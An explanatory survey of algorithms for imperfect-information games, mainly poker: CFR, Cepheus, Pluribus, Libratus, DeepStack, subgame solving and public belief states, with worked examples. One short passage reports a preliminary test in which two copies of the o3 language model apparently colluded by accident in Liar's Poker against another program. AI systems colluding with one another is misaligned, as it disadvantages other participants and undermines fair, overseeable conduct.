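Regret matching suits games with a single decision. In principle it could treat each complete poker strategy as one action, but there are far too many. Even Leduc hold'em, which uses only six cards, has 288 information sets and more than 10^86 strategies that don't randomise. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed that a program can instead run regret matching separately at each information set, a method called counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR.

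To do this, the program needs a measure of what an action is worth at one information set. The counterfactual value of an information set is the player's average result from there on, supposing that the player had deliberately played to reach it while the cards and the opponent behaved as usual. In iteration t, the regret for action a at information set I is

r_t(I, a) = π(I) × (value of always choosing a at I − value of the current strategy at I),

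where π(I) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions allow the player to get to I. The player's own earlier choices don't enter into π(I). If they did, a player who had stopped checking kings would never find out how best to continue after checking one.

In the method's first iteration on Kuhn's game, both players choose every action half the time. When the first player holds the jack, a bet wins one chip if the second player folds and loses two if the second player calls, for an average of −1/2. A check loses one chip if the second player also checks. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls with equal probability and loses 3/2 on average, so checking is worth −5/4. The current strategy, half bets and half checks, is worth −7/8. The first player holds the jack in one deal out of three, so the regret is 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking,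 and so in the second iteration the first player bets every jack.

The second player now always calls with a queen or a king, because calling with either did better than folding against those half-random bets. Every bluff therefore loses two chips. Checking would have lost only one, because the first player now folds a jack when the second player bets. The regret for checking is 1/3, which brings the totals to 1/8 for betting and 5/24 for checking. The first player bets the jack with probability 3/8 in the third iteration, after 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second. At equilibrium the probability is between 0 and 1/3.

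Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over whole strategies is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. If regret matching drives each of these regrets towards zero, the overall regret also goes towards zero, and the argument about averages applies as before. When the program averages the strategies at an information set, it weights each iteration by how likely the player was to get there under that iteration's strategy. For example, an iteration in which the first player bet every king has zero weight in the average of what to do after checking a king.

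They also proved a limit on the average regret, namely

(range of possible results) × (number of information sets) × √(number of actions) / √T.

For one player in Kuhn's game this is 4 × 6 × √2 / √T, or about 34/√T, so it takes about 11.5 million iterations to guarantee a regret below a hundredth of a chip. In practice CFR does much better than the guarantee. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it on a version of limit hold'em shrunk by grouping similar cards. After 200 million sampled iterations, the program had a fairly accurate solution to the smaller game, though it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average.

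### Cepheus

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a near-equilibrium strategy for all of heads-up limit hold'em. They used CFR+, a faster version of CFR that resets a running total to zero whenever it turns negative. In the Kuhn example, the second player's total for folding a queen to a bet stands at −5/12 after two iterations. Under CFR, the second player doesn't try folding again until it has made up that deficit, whereas under CFR+ a single iteration in which folding does better is enough. Strass (2026) notes in *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation* that this makes the program react sooner when a previously poor action improves.

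The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and completed 1,579 iterations. Bowling and colleagues then calculated the best response to the result and found an exploitability of just under 0.1 bb/100. They call the game "essentially" solved because no human could detect the remaining error. Someone who knew the best response, never made a mistake, and played 200 hands an hour for twelve hours a day over seventy years would still finish behind Cepheus one time in twenty through bad luck. The calculation also shows that the dealer, who acts last in every betting round but the first, has an advantage of 8.8 to 9.0 bb/100.

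The standard proof covers only the average strategy, so in theory that is the one to keep, but Cepheus uses the strategy from the end of the run. Bowling and colleagues had computed both and found the average more exploitable. With CFR+, the current strategy tends to converge without averaging. The result for Cepheus doesn't depend on the proof, because Bowling and colleagues measured the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

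Cepheus chooses its actions using only the cards and betting in the current hand. By the repeated-game argument, even an opponent with perfect memory of every earlier hand can win at most 0.1 bb/100 from it when the two alternate as dealer. Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professionals at the much larger no-limit game, also build on CFR, but neither has a measured exploitability this low.

### Opponents who lose by their own errors

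Equilibrium play in poker can earn money as well as protect a player from being exploited. This differs from rock-paper-scissors, where choosing each move at random with equal probability only ties on average.

Rock-paper-scissors is unusual in that every throw does equally well against the equilibrium strategy. If the rules allowed a fourth throw, string, which loses one unit to each of the other three, the equilibrium would still be to mix rock, paper and scissors evenly and never throw string. But an opponent who threw string one time in ten would lose an average of a tenth of a unit per round to an equilibrium player who kept no record of past throws. A throw can lose to the equilibrium even if it is useful against some opponents. If string instead beat rock for two units and lost two to paper and to scissors, it would be the best reply to someone who always throws rock, but it would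 still lose two thirds of a unit on average to the even mixture.

Poker has many such actions. A value mistake is an action that earns less against equilibrium play than the best action available. A frequency mistake is choosing in the wrong proportions among actions that earn the same against equilibrium play. Every mistake in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is a frequency mistake, but the second player in Kuhn poker can make both kinds. The table shows how much some mistakes lose per hand on average against two of the first player's equilibrium strategies, one that never opens with a bet (a = 0) and one that opens with a bet on every king and a third of jacks (a = 1/3).

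| Second player's error | Cost when a = 0 | Cost when a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with a jack | 0 | 1/6 |
| Folds a king to a bet | 0 | 1/6 |
| Bets a queen after a check | 1/6 | 0 |
| Checks a king after a check | 1/18 | 1/9 |
| Calls a bet with a queen too often or too seldom | 0 | 0 |
| Bluffs with a jack too often or too seldom | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are frequency mistakes, and no equilibrium strategy for the first player gains from them. The others are value mistakes, but each equilibrium strategy gains from a different set of them. For example, if the first player never opens with a bet, the second player has no chance to call one badly. Equally safe equilibrium strategies can therefore earn quite different amounts from the same weak opponent.

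Brown and Sandholm write that equilibrium play wins on average if the opponent ever chooses suboptimal actions. This is true of value mistakes that come up in play. Hold'em is complicated enough that they come up constantly, and people find it hard even to tie against equilibrium play. After Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online, visitors played more than 3.5 million hands against it and lost 17 bb/100. Many of these visitors were casual players, so they also took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The best fifth still lost 8.7 bb/100. Professionals often hope to win about 5 bb/100 from a weaker opponent. Cepheus won these amounts with no information about who it was playing.

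Cepheus won much less from other programs than a best response would have. The table shows both amounts for four earlier hold'em programs, in bb/100.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | 2.2 | 23.5 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 1.9 | 44.1 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 0.9 | 3.7 |

Polaris had narrowly beaten a team of professionals, but an opponent who knew its strategy could have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. The difference comes from frequency mistakes, and from value mistakes in situations that Cepheus rarely creates but a best response would steer towards. So the equilibrium player does win from opponents' errors, but against good opponents it may miss most of the money it could have won.

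In *A Pile of Non-Mistakes*, the poker professional Galfond describes how frequency mistakes arise among people who study with solvers. A student practises against near-equilibrium play and appears to lose almost nothing. Checking and bluffing on the last betting round earn about the same against such play, so the training software never reports a single decision not to bluff as a mistake. Together, though, these decisions leave the student bluffing far too little, and an attentive opponent starts folding to every large bet.

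A lecturer in a poker course on MIT OpenCourseWare concluded that equilibrium play is not necessarily the best way to play, even with two players. The repeated-game argument establishes a minimum for a player's results, but a player who wants to do better than that can still use the history of past hands.

### Three or more players

Most poker games have more than two players, and the guarantee doesn't hold for them. In a two-player game, every equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game whatever the opponent does, so any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. With three players, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

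Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game. Each player picks a point on a ring without seeing the others' choices, and wants to be as far from the other players as possible. With three players, every even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. On a clock face, three of them are 12, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and 2, 6 and 10. Suppose each player works out a different one of these and takes a place in it, so that the first picks 12, the second 5 and the third 6. The players at 5 and 6 are now next to each other, and half the ring is empty. Each player has followed an equilibrium, but their combined choices are not an equilibrium, because the player at 6 would gain by moving.

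A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can also lose money. Suppose three people each show heads or tails at the same time, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one unit. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium, because each breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Always showing heads is also an equilibrium if all three do it. Now suppose two of them always show heads while the third chooses at random. The third player differs from the others half the time and loses an average of one unit per round, despite playing a strategy from the first equilibrium. The other two need not have agreed to do this. The third player can notice the pattern from the record of a few rounds and stop losing by showing heads as well.

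In theory, past hands can also matter because they allow players to cooperate and punish each other. Suppose two players at a larger table would both profit at the others' expense if they stopped raising each other. Either could earn more in any single hand by breaking the arrangement. Over a long session, however, each can keep to it only as long as the other does, and retaliate afterwards. If neither knows which hand will be the last, the threat of retaliation can be enough to sustain the arrangement, and their strategies then have to depend on earlier hands. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because no arrangement can benefit both players.

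Finding an equilibrium is also harder. Nobody knows an efficient method for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one if you add a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other two's total. With several players, CFR still shrinks each player's regret, but the average strategies need not approach a Nash equilibrium. Strass explains that, in general, CFR guarantees convergence only to looser kinds of equilibrium, such as those in which players coordinate through a shared signal.

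### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm answered the objection by building a program and testing it. They aimed to beat strong humans consistently at six-player no-limit hold'em, rather than to find an equilibrium, because it was unclear that one would help.

Pluribus got its basic strategy, or blueprint, from a sampling form of CFR in which six copies of the program played one another, starting from random play and using no human hands. To make the game manageable, the designers grouped similar cards together and allowed at most 14 bet sizes at any decision. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. In the first betting round, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint. Later in the hand, it calculates a finer strategy for the current situation by looking a limited distance ahead. Beyond that point, it lets each player choose among four strategies: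 the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided plan does badly because the other players can switch to whichever strategy exploits it. Before playing its actual hand, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold.

Pluribus doesn't use earlier hands or adapt to its opponents' habits, so its strategy is the same on the first hand as on the ten-thousandth.

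In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least a million dollars at poker. The players kept the same aliases throughout, so they could track one another's habits and the program's. They shared $50,000 according to their results. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5. A program that only broke even would have a 2.8% chance of doing at least this well. Luck still plays a large part over 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm mention in their supplement that the professionals played 13 hands too many, which would have raised the win rate to 5.1 if counted.

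In a second test, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias played 5,000 hands each and together lost 3.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5. Facebook AI (2019), which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, also reported results for Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost 0.5 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.0, which is close to a tie. Elias thought the program's main strength was consistently mixing its actions at random, which he said most people can't do.

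The professionals had the full record of past hands and good reason to use it, but in several thousand hands they didn't find a way to beat a strategy that never changed. This is strong practical evidence that a six-player program can ignore session history and still win. It doesn't refute the theoretical objection, because the rules of poker forbid the most dangerous form of cooperation and the organisers had asked players not to collude. Facebook AI cautions that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude, and that self-play methods like this one fail in some very simple coordination games.

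### Games where everybody stays in

Six-player hold'em may also be less of a test than the number of players suggests, because most players fold in the first betting round and many hands are then contests between two. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Beyond Reasoning* and turn to Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which nobody can fold, so all the players stay involved until the end. Each player holds a private string of digits, traditionally the serial number of a banknote. Players take turns to bid on how often some digit appears across all the strings, such as "four 2s", or to challenge the last bid. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder may raise the bid once more or let it stand. The players then count the digits, and the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was good and pays one to each if it wasn't.

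Dewey and colleagues' program, Solly, learned by self-play a reduced version of the game in which each player has three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. CFR would have been too slow for the long sequences of bids, so they trained a neural network by a method that is known to approach equilibrium with two players but has no such guarantee with three. Like Pluribus, Solly doesn't adapt during a match.

Against two experienced human players at a time, Solly won 54% of 100 hands and gained 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. A program equal to its opponents would win or lose by at least that much about 27% of the time, so the result is consistent with Solly being no better than the humans. Dewey and colleagues also trained programs specifically to beat Solly in the three-player game. These won about 0.25 units per hand, and better-trained programs might win more. Solly therefore plays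 at the level of strong humans, but an opponent who learned its habits could beat it, and 100 hands gave the humans little time to learn them.

In a preliminary test, Solly played three-handed against two copies of o3, a language model from OpenAI. The copy that bid right after the other won 15 units per 100 hands, while the other copy lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect accidental collusion. Both copies bid according to the digits they held, hardly ever bluffed, and took other players' bids at face value, so one copy's bids gave the other reliable information. The researchers expect that human players would soon notice how much these bids revealed and win easily. Solly could not notice this because it has no memory of previous hands.

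## The view that the difference lies inside a single hand

Two strangers who play one hand of poker and never meet again have no session history. Some researchers hold that the methods that work in chess would fail even in this game. Lookahead works in chess because each position has a value of its own. On this view, the value of a poker position depends instead on the players' strategies, including what they would have done with cards they don't hold.

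Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, make the argument without cards, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors is worth two units instead of one.

### Lookahead with perfect scores

Rock now takes two units from scissors, scissors takes two from paper, and paper still takes one from rock. If a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who knows them earns on average:

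- 2s − p by throwing rock,
- r − 2s by throwing paper,
- 2p − 2r by throwing scissors.

Both players have the same choices and payoffs, so the game is worth zero, and an equilibrium strategy has to keep all three amounts at zero or below. That requires 2s ≤ p, p ≤ r and r ≤ 2s, so r = p = 2s. Since the probabilities add up to one, the player throws rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Mixing evenly, which was safe under the old rules, would lose a third of a unit per round to an opponent who always throws rock.

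Suppose the first player chooses early and hides the choice under a cup, and suppose a program makes this choice in the way a chess program would. It looks one move ahead, to the three positions with rock, paper or scissors under the cup, and gives each its exact equilibrium value. The second player's equilibrium strategy is the same 40%, 40% and 20%, so the scores are:

- rock: 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0,
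- paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0,
- scissors: −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.

The program cannot recover the equilibrium strategy from three zeros. Because every choice scores the same, always hiding scissors looks as good as any other strategy, yet it loses two units a round to an opponent who throws rock. Exact values one move ahead are enough to play chess perfectly, but they do not help here. A better method of scoring positions would not help either, because the scores are already exact.

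The zeros are right only if the second player plays the equilibrium mixture. If the first player hides scissors every time, the second player's best reply is rock, and the position with scissors under the cup is worth −2. The value of that position therefore depends on how often the first player would have chosen rock or paper.

The same thing happens in Kuhn's game. At equilibrium, betting a jack and checking it both lose one chip on average, so a player who looks only at those averages has no reason to limit bluffing to one jack in three. In their paper on Libratus, Brown and Sandholm make the general point that the value of an action depends on the probability that the player chooses it.

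### Branches that nobody took

Dividing a game into parts helps greatly in chess and checkers. A player can work out an endgame without knowing how the players reached it, and researchers solved checkers by dividing it into smaller games. Poker is harder to divide. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, using a game they call Coin Toss.

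A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. The first player may sell the coin, which earns 50 cents on average if it landed heads and costs 50 cents if it landed tails. If the first player doesn't sell, the second player guesses how the coin landed. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

Suppose the second player guesses heads with probability h. If the first player refuses to sell, they earn an average of 1 − 2h dollars with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. When h is 1/4, these averages are +0.50 and −0.50, the same as selling, so the first player averages zero whatever they do. The first player gains by keeping tails if h is higher, or by keeping heads if it is lower, so 1/4 is the best the second player can do.

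If the two sale prices are swapped so that tails sells well, the best h becomes 3/4. The second player still has the same two guesses with the same payoffs, and still doesn't know how the coin landed. The only change is to the price of a sale that didn't take place, which matters because it affects which coins the first player would have kept.

In poker, folding or betting a different amount corresponds to selling the coin. A player who faces a large bet has to consider which hands the opponent would have played differently. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, add that this reasoning is circular. How much the opponent's bets reveal about the opponent's cards depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards, which depends on how the player has bet.

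One approach is to solve the whole game at once, as Bowling and colleagues did for limit hold'em. But heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, closer in size to Go, and no computer could visit them all even once.

### Improving a strategy during play

Designers of no-limit programs therefore begin, as with Pluribus, by computing a blueprint strategy for a simplified game. The blueprint can be detailed for the start of a hand but has to be crude for the later rounds, which have far more situations. Subgame solving recomputes the strategy in finer detail for the part of the game the players have reached. This part starts from the shared cards and the betting, which both players can see, and includes every combination of private cards they might hold.

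*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a small example. One player hides a coin with heads or tails up, and the other guesses which. A correct guess of heads earns the guesser one unit from the hider, a correct guess of tails earns two, and a wrong guess earns nothing. A guesser who says heads with probability q earns q on average when the coin shows heads, and 2(1 − q) when it shows tails. These are equal when q is 2/3, so at equilibrium the guesser says heads two times in three and earns 2/3 of a unit on average. The hider also chooses heads two times in three.

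Suppose the blueprint has both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. The guesser then earns an average of 1/2 against heads and 1 against tails. A hider who knows this always hides heads, so the guesser's blueprint strategy falls short of the equilibrium value by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The hider has now chosen, and the guesser wants to improve on the blueprint before guessing.

The obvious method is to assume that the hider followed the blueprint. Heads and tails are then equally likely, a guess of heads earns 1/2 on average, and a guess of tails earns 1, so the guesser should always say tails. But a hider who always hides heads then loses nothing. The recalculation has raised the guesser's exploitability fourfold, from 1/6 to 2/3. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving.

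A more accurate belief about the hider doesn't solve the problem. If the guesser thinks the probability of heads is above 2/3, the calculation's answer is always to say heads, and if below, always tails. If the guesser believes it is exactly 2/3, which is correct at equilibrium, every strategy earns 2/3, so the calculation can't single one out. This is the same failure as in the one-move lookahead.

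### Letting the opponent opt out

The alternative makes no assumption about how the opponent got here. Brown and Sandholm credit it to Burch, Johanson and Bowling, who published it in 2014 as a way to save memory. It has four steps:

1. For each private hand the opponent might hold, calculate the most that hand could earn from here on against the blueprint.
2. Add an imaginary decision at the start of the subgame, in which the opponent, knowing their own hand, either continues or opts out and takes that amount.
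3. Solve the enlarged game.
4. Use the resulting strategy for the player, and throw away the one for the opponent.

Researchers call the added decision a gadget, and this version the resolving gadget. The player can always reuse the blueprint, which leaves the opponent nothing to gain by continuing. A solution therefore does at least as well as the blueprint against every hand, so the method is safe, meaning that the new strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

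In the coin game, a hider with heads can opt out by paying 1/2, and a hider with tails can opt out by paying 1. The hider continues only when she expects to lose less by doing so. The guesser therefore collects the smaller of 1/2 and q when the coin is heads, and the smaller of 1 and 2(1 − q) when it is tails. To collect the full 1/2 and the full 1, the guesser needs q to be at least 1/2 and at most 1/2, so q must equal 1/2, as it does in the blueprint.

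In this example, the safety requirement leaves no room for improvement, even though the guesser could gain 1/6 by moving to equilibrium. Saying heads two times in three would raise the guesser's earnings against heads from 1/2 to 2/3 but lower them against tails from 1 to 2/3, and the method forbids any loss against tails. But the guesser would earn the full 1 only if the hider made a mistake, since against the blueprint the hider loses 1 by hiding tails and only 1/2 by hiding heads.

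Brown and Sandholm use this observation to loosen the rule. The player may let the opponent recover part of the loss from an earlier mistake, provided it is still a mistake. For example, everyone should immediately fold a seven and a two of different suits in heads-up hold'em, so a program need not account much for how well that hand would do later. In the coin game, the guesser can set the value of opting out with tails at 1/2 as well. Any q from 1/2 to 3/4 is then a solution, which allows the equilibrium strategy but doesn't single it out.

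Their other change is to set the opt-out payoffs at estimates of what each hand would earn at equilibrium. With a payoff of 2/3 for both heads and tails, the only solution in the coin game is q = 2/3, the equilibrium. This change removes the strict guarantee, because bad estimates can produce a strategy worse than the blueprint. But a poor strategy can still provide good estimates. Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified version of a small hold'em game, 0.02% of the full game's size. An opponent could win 11.2 bb/100 from one of the resulting strategies, but the simplified solution's estimate of the second player's advantage was 3.5 bb/100, close to the true figure of 3.7.

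Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) give a more extreme example in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if the blueprint always throws rock, the safe method returns the same blueprint, because any other strategy would win less against scissors. In other games, the method allows better strategies but doesn't require them. In one coin game, the guesser can also forfeit, which is never sensible, and the blueprint forfeits half the time. The equilibrium strategy is a safe solution, but so is continuing to forfeit. The researchers choose among the safe solutions by assuming that the opponent occasionally continues into the subgame by mistake, with each hand about as often as it would get there under the blueprint. In tests on three small games, this sometimes more than halved exploitability compared with an ordinary safe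 solution.

### How much it helps in poker

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and is small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. They made three blueprints, which sorted about 1.3 million situations after the first three shared cards into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The table gives the resulting strategies' exploitability in bb/100.

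| Play after the shared cards | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 28.4 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| Unsafe solving | 6.6 | 3.8 | 39.7 |
| Safe solving | 18.0 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Estimated opt-out payoffs | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| The same, allowing for earlier mistakes and errors in the estimates | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Unsafe solving greatly improved the two cruder blueprints but made the best one almost ten times worse. Safe solving helped every time but removed less than half of the exploitability. The version in the last row removed at least three quarters of it.

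A larger gain came from computing new replies to bets that the blueprint leaves out. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size they had a reply for. In another test, Brown and Sandholm let the opponent bet three quarters of the pot against a program whose simplified game had only half-pot and full-pot bets. With rounding, the program's exploitability was 146.5 bb/100, nearly twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Solving a new subgame after each unexpected bet reduced it to between 11.9 and 15.0 bb/100.

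### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University using these methods. It follows a detailed blueprint for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it uses the blueprint only to estimate opt-out payoffs, and calculates its play to the end of the hand without grouping any cards. Whenever the opponent bets an amount missing from the current calculation, Libratus solves the remaining game again with that bet included. It uses unsafe solving only when it first reaches the third round, because this did well in tests and needed less preparation, and uses safe methods after that.

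In January 2017 Libratus became the first program to beat top players at heads-up no-limit hold'em. It played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the game. The professionals shared $200,000, partly according to their results. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7.7, and finished ahead of each of them.

Brown and Sandholm also tested how much of Libratus's strength came from subgame solving by playing versions of it against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program and the winner of the 2016 computer poker championship. With the blueprint alone, Libratus lost 0.8 bb/100, give or take 1.5. With subgame solving, it won 6.3, give or take 2.8. Recalculating during each hand thus turned a roughly even match into a clear win. Deleting the blueprint's rarest actions in the later rounds achieved part of this gain with less computation,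 producing a win of 1.8, give or take 2.1. But that range includes zero, and the change made the program more predictable.

Libratus did keep a record of earlier hands. Each day its designers' software picked out first-round bet sizes that the humans used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. Overnight it computed near-equilibrium replies to some of them and added these to the blueprint. The software used the record to find gaps in Libratus's own strategy, and most of the repairs would have worked against any opponent. But one kind of repair assumed that the opponent would always choose a particular bet size, and Libratus used it only against opponents who did so most of the time.

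### Several scores for each position

Libratus always calculated to the end of the hand, which was too slow for the first two rounds, so it used a blueprint for those. The blueprint took millions of processor-core hours to compute and terabytes of memory to store. To calculate from the start of a hand, a program has to stop partway and score the positions it has reached, as a chess program does, but in poker a single score per position isn't enough.

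Brown and colleagues solved this by giving each position several scores, one for each of several strategies that the opponent might follow for the rest of the game. At the point where the search stops, the opponent chooses among these strategies. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the natural choices are to throw rock, paper or scissors, which gives these scores for the first player:

| Under the cup | Opponent continues with rock | With paper | With scissors |
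|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The opponent must choose a column without seeing what is under the cup, just as in poker the opponent must make one choice for each information set. Solving this table gives the correct probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Brown and colleagues proved that, with enough strategies to choose from, any solution of the shortened game is part of an equilibrium for the full game.

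The solution depends on which strategies are on the list. If the list contained only rock and paper, the solution would be for the first player to hide paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%. The first player would expect to earn 0.4 units per round, but would lose an average of 1.6 to an opponent who threw scissors.

A full list of the opponent's strategies would be impossibly long in poker, but a short one works well because the opponent chooses separately at each information set where the search stops. Ten strategies at a hundred such points allow 10^100 combinations. One way to make the list is to distort the blueprint, for example by multiplying the probability of every fold by ten. If the blueprint is close to equilibrium, such distortions are mostly frequency mistakes, which lose the opponent nothing unless the player reacts. Including them prevents the player from relying on the opponent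 to mix actions in the right proportions.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea with Modicum, a program that took 700 core-hours to prepare and runs on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the first two betting rounds, it looks ahead to the end of the current round. After that, it looks ahead to the end of the hand. The opponent chooses among ten strategies at the end of the first round and four at the end of the second. The table shows Modicum's results against two championship winners in bb/100, with 95% margins of error.

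| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −5.7 ± 1.3 | −1.1 ± 0.8 |
| Lookahead with one score per position | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −0.1 ± 1.5 |
| Lookahead with several scores | +0.6 ± 0.5 | +1.1 ± 0.9 |

Lookahead with a single score, which fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, did fairly well here. Some of its gain probably came from the last two rounds, where the calculation runs to the end of the hand and so needs no scores. Match results can also hide weaknesses that neither opponent was built to look for. When Brown and colleagues measured exploitability directly in the shortened hold'em game, replying to an unexpected bet with a single score per position was worse than rounding the bet. With 16 scores per position, the reply was nearly as good as if the blueprint had included that bet.

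Pluribus uses the same technique when it gives each player four strategies for the rest of the hand. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) calls this the program's key technique and adds that the technique works beyond two-player zero-sum games.

### DeepStack

Before Modicum and Pluribus existed, Moravčík and colleagues had found another way to stop early. DeepStack, which they built at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, has no blueprint. It calculates a new strategy each time it acts, uses it for that one action, and discards it.

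Between actions, DeepStack keeps only two lists. The first is its own range, the probability of each private hand it could hold given how it has played so far. The second gives a value for each hand the opponent could hold, which serves as the opt-out payoff in the next calculation. After DeepStack acts, it updates both lists from the strategy it just computed. When a shared card appears, it removes the hands that are now impossible and looks up the new values. When the opponent acts, it changes neither list, because the second already limits what each opposing hand can earn whichever bet the opponent chooses. DeepStack therefore doesn't need an estimate of which hands would have bet that way.

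In the first two betting rounds it looks ahead only to the end of the round, where a neural network estimates what every possible hand is worth to each player. The network's inputs are the size of the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges, so its estimates change whenever the strategies under consideration change. To train it, the researchers generated and solved 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card, then used the resulting network to help solve another million after the third. During play, a calculation takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

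Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of CFR iterations in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof doesn't quite cover the program they tested, because DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes to save time.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack over the internet. DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), or 48.6 after a correction for luck. Eleven players finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh lost an estimated 7.0 bb/100, which was within the margin of error of 11.9.

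DeepStack's margin over professionals was more than three times that of Libratus, but the opposition was weaker. Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game and that nobody had shown it beating the earlier programs. Only the top three finishers won prize money. Two of the eleven who finished lost about 101 bb/100, more than the 75 they would have lost by folding every hand.

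A second test gives better evidence about the strategy itself. It uses a program called local best response, which is given the probability of every action its opponent might take. From these it calculates the opponent's range and picks the action that would earn the most if there were no further betting. It won more than 300 bb/100 from each of three earlier championship programs but lost at least 35 bb/100 to DeepStack in every setting the researchers tried. DeepStack's strategy doesn't depend on earlier hands, so an opponent with a perfect record of its play could learn only the probabilities that local best response already had. But local best response looks barely one step ahead, and a deeper search might find weaknesses it missed.

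## The view that a larger definition of state removes the difference

DeepStack's network values a poker position from the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges. One way to remove the difference from chess is to count those ranges as part of the position. A chess position already includes a few things that a photograph of the board would not show, such as castling rights. On this view, poker is like chess but with much larger positions, and one method can play both.

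### The referee's game

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the conversion with a simple card game. Two players each receive one card from a pack of 52, and on each turn a player folds, calls or raises. Suppose that only a referee can see the cards, so the players don't know even their own. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each card they might hold. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the card the player actually holds. Both players hear the announcement and see the action.

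Players can do just as well without seeing their cards, because the announcement can give a different plan for each possible card. It covers all 52, so it doesn't reveal which card a player has. Neither player has private information any more, so both can use Bayes' rule to work out the same probabilities for every card.

Kuhn poker uses only three cards, so the arithmetic is short. Suppose the first player announces an equilibrium strategy of betting one third of the time with a jack, never with a queen and always with a king, and the referee then bets.

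| First player's card | Before | Announced chance of a bet | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Queen | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

The products add up to 4/9, and dividing each by 4/9 gives the last column. The second player's card probabilities change too. The first player now probably has the king, so the second player has the jack with probability 3/8, the queen with probability 1/2 and the king with probability 1/8.

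These probabilities and the information everyone can see make up a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game each public belief state has a single value, just as a chess position does. Here the second player loses 5/8 of a chip on average. If the first player had announced a plan to bet only with kings, the second player would lose one chip. If the plan had been to bet with every jack and king, the second player would win a quarter of a chip. In the ordinary game all three cases look the same to the second player, and no single value is correct for all of them. In the referee's game they are three different positions, and backward induction works on them as it does in chess.

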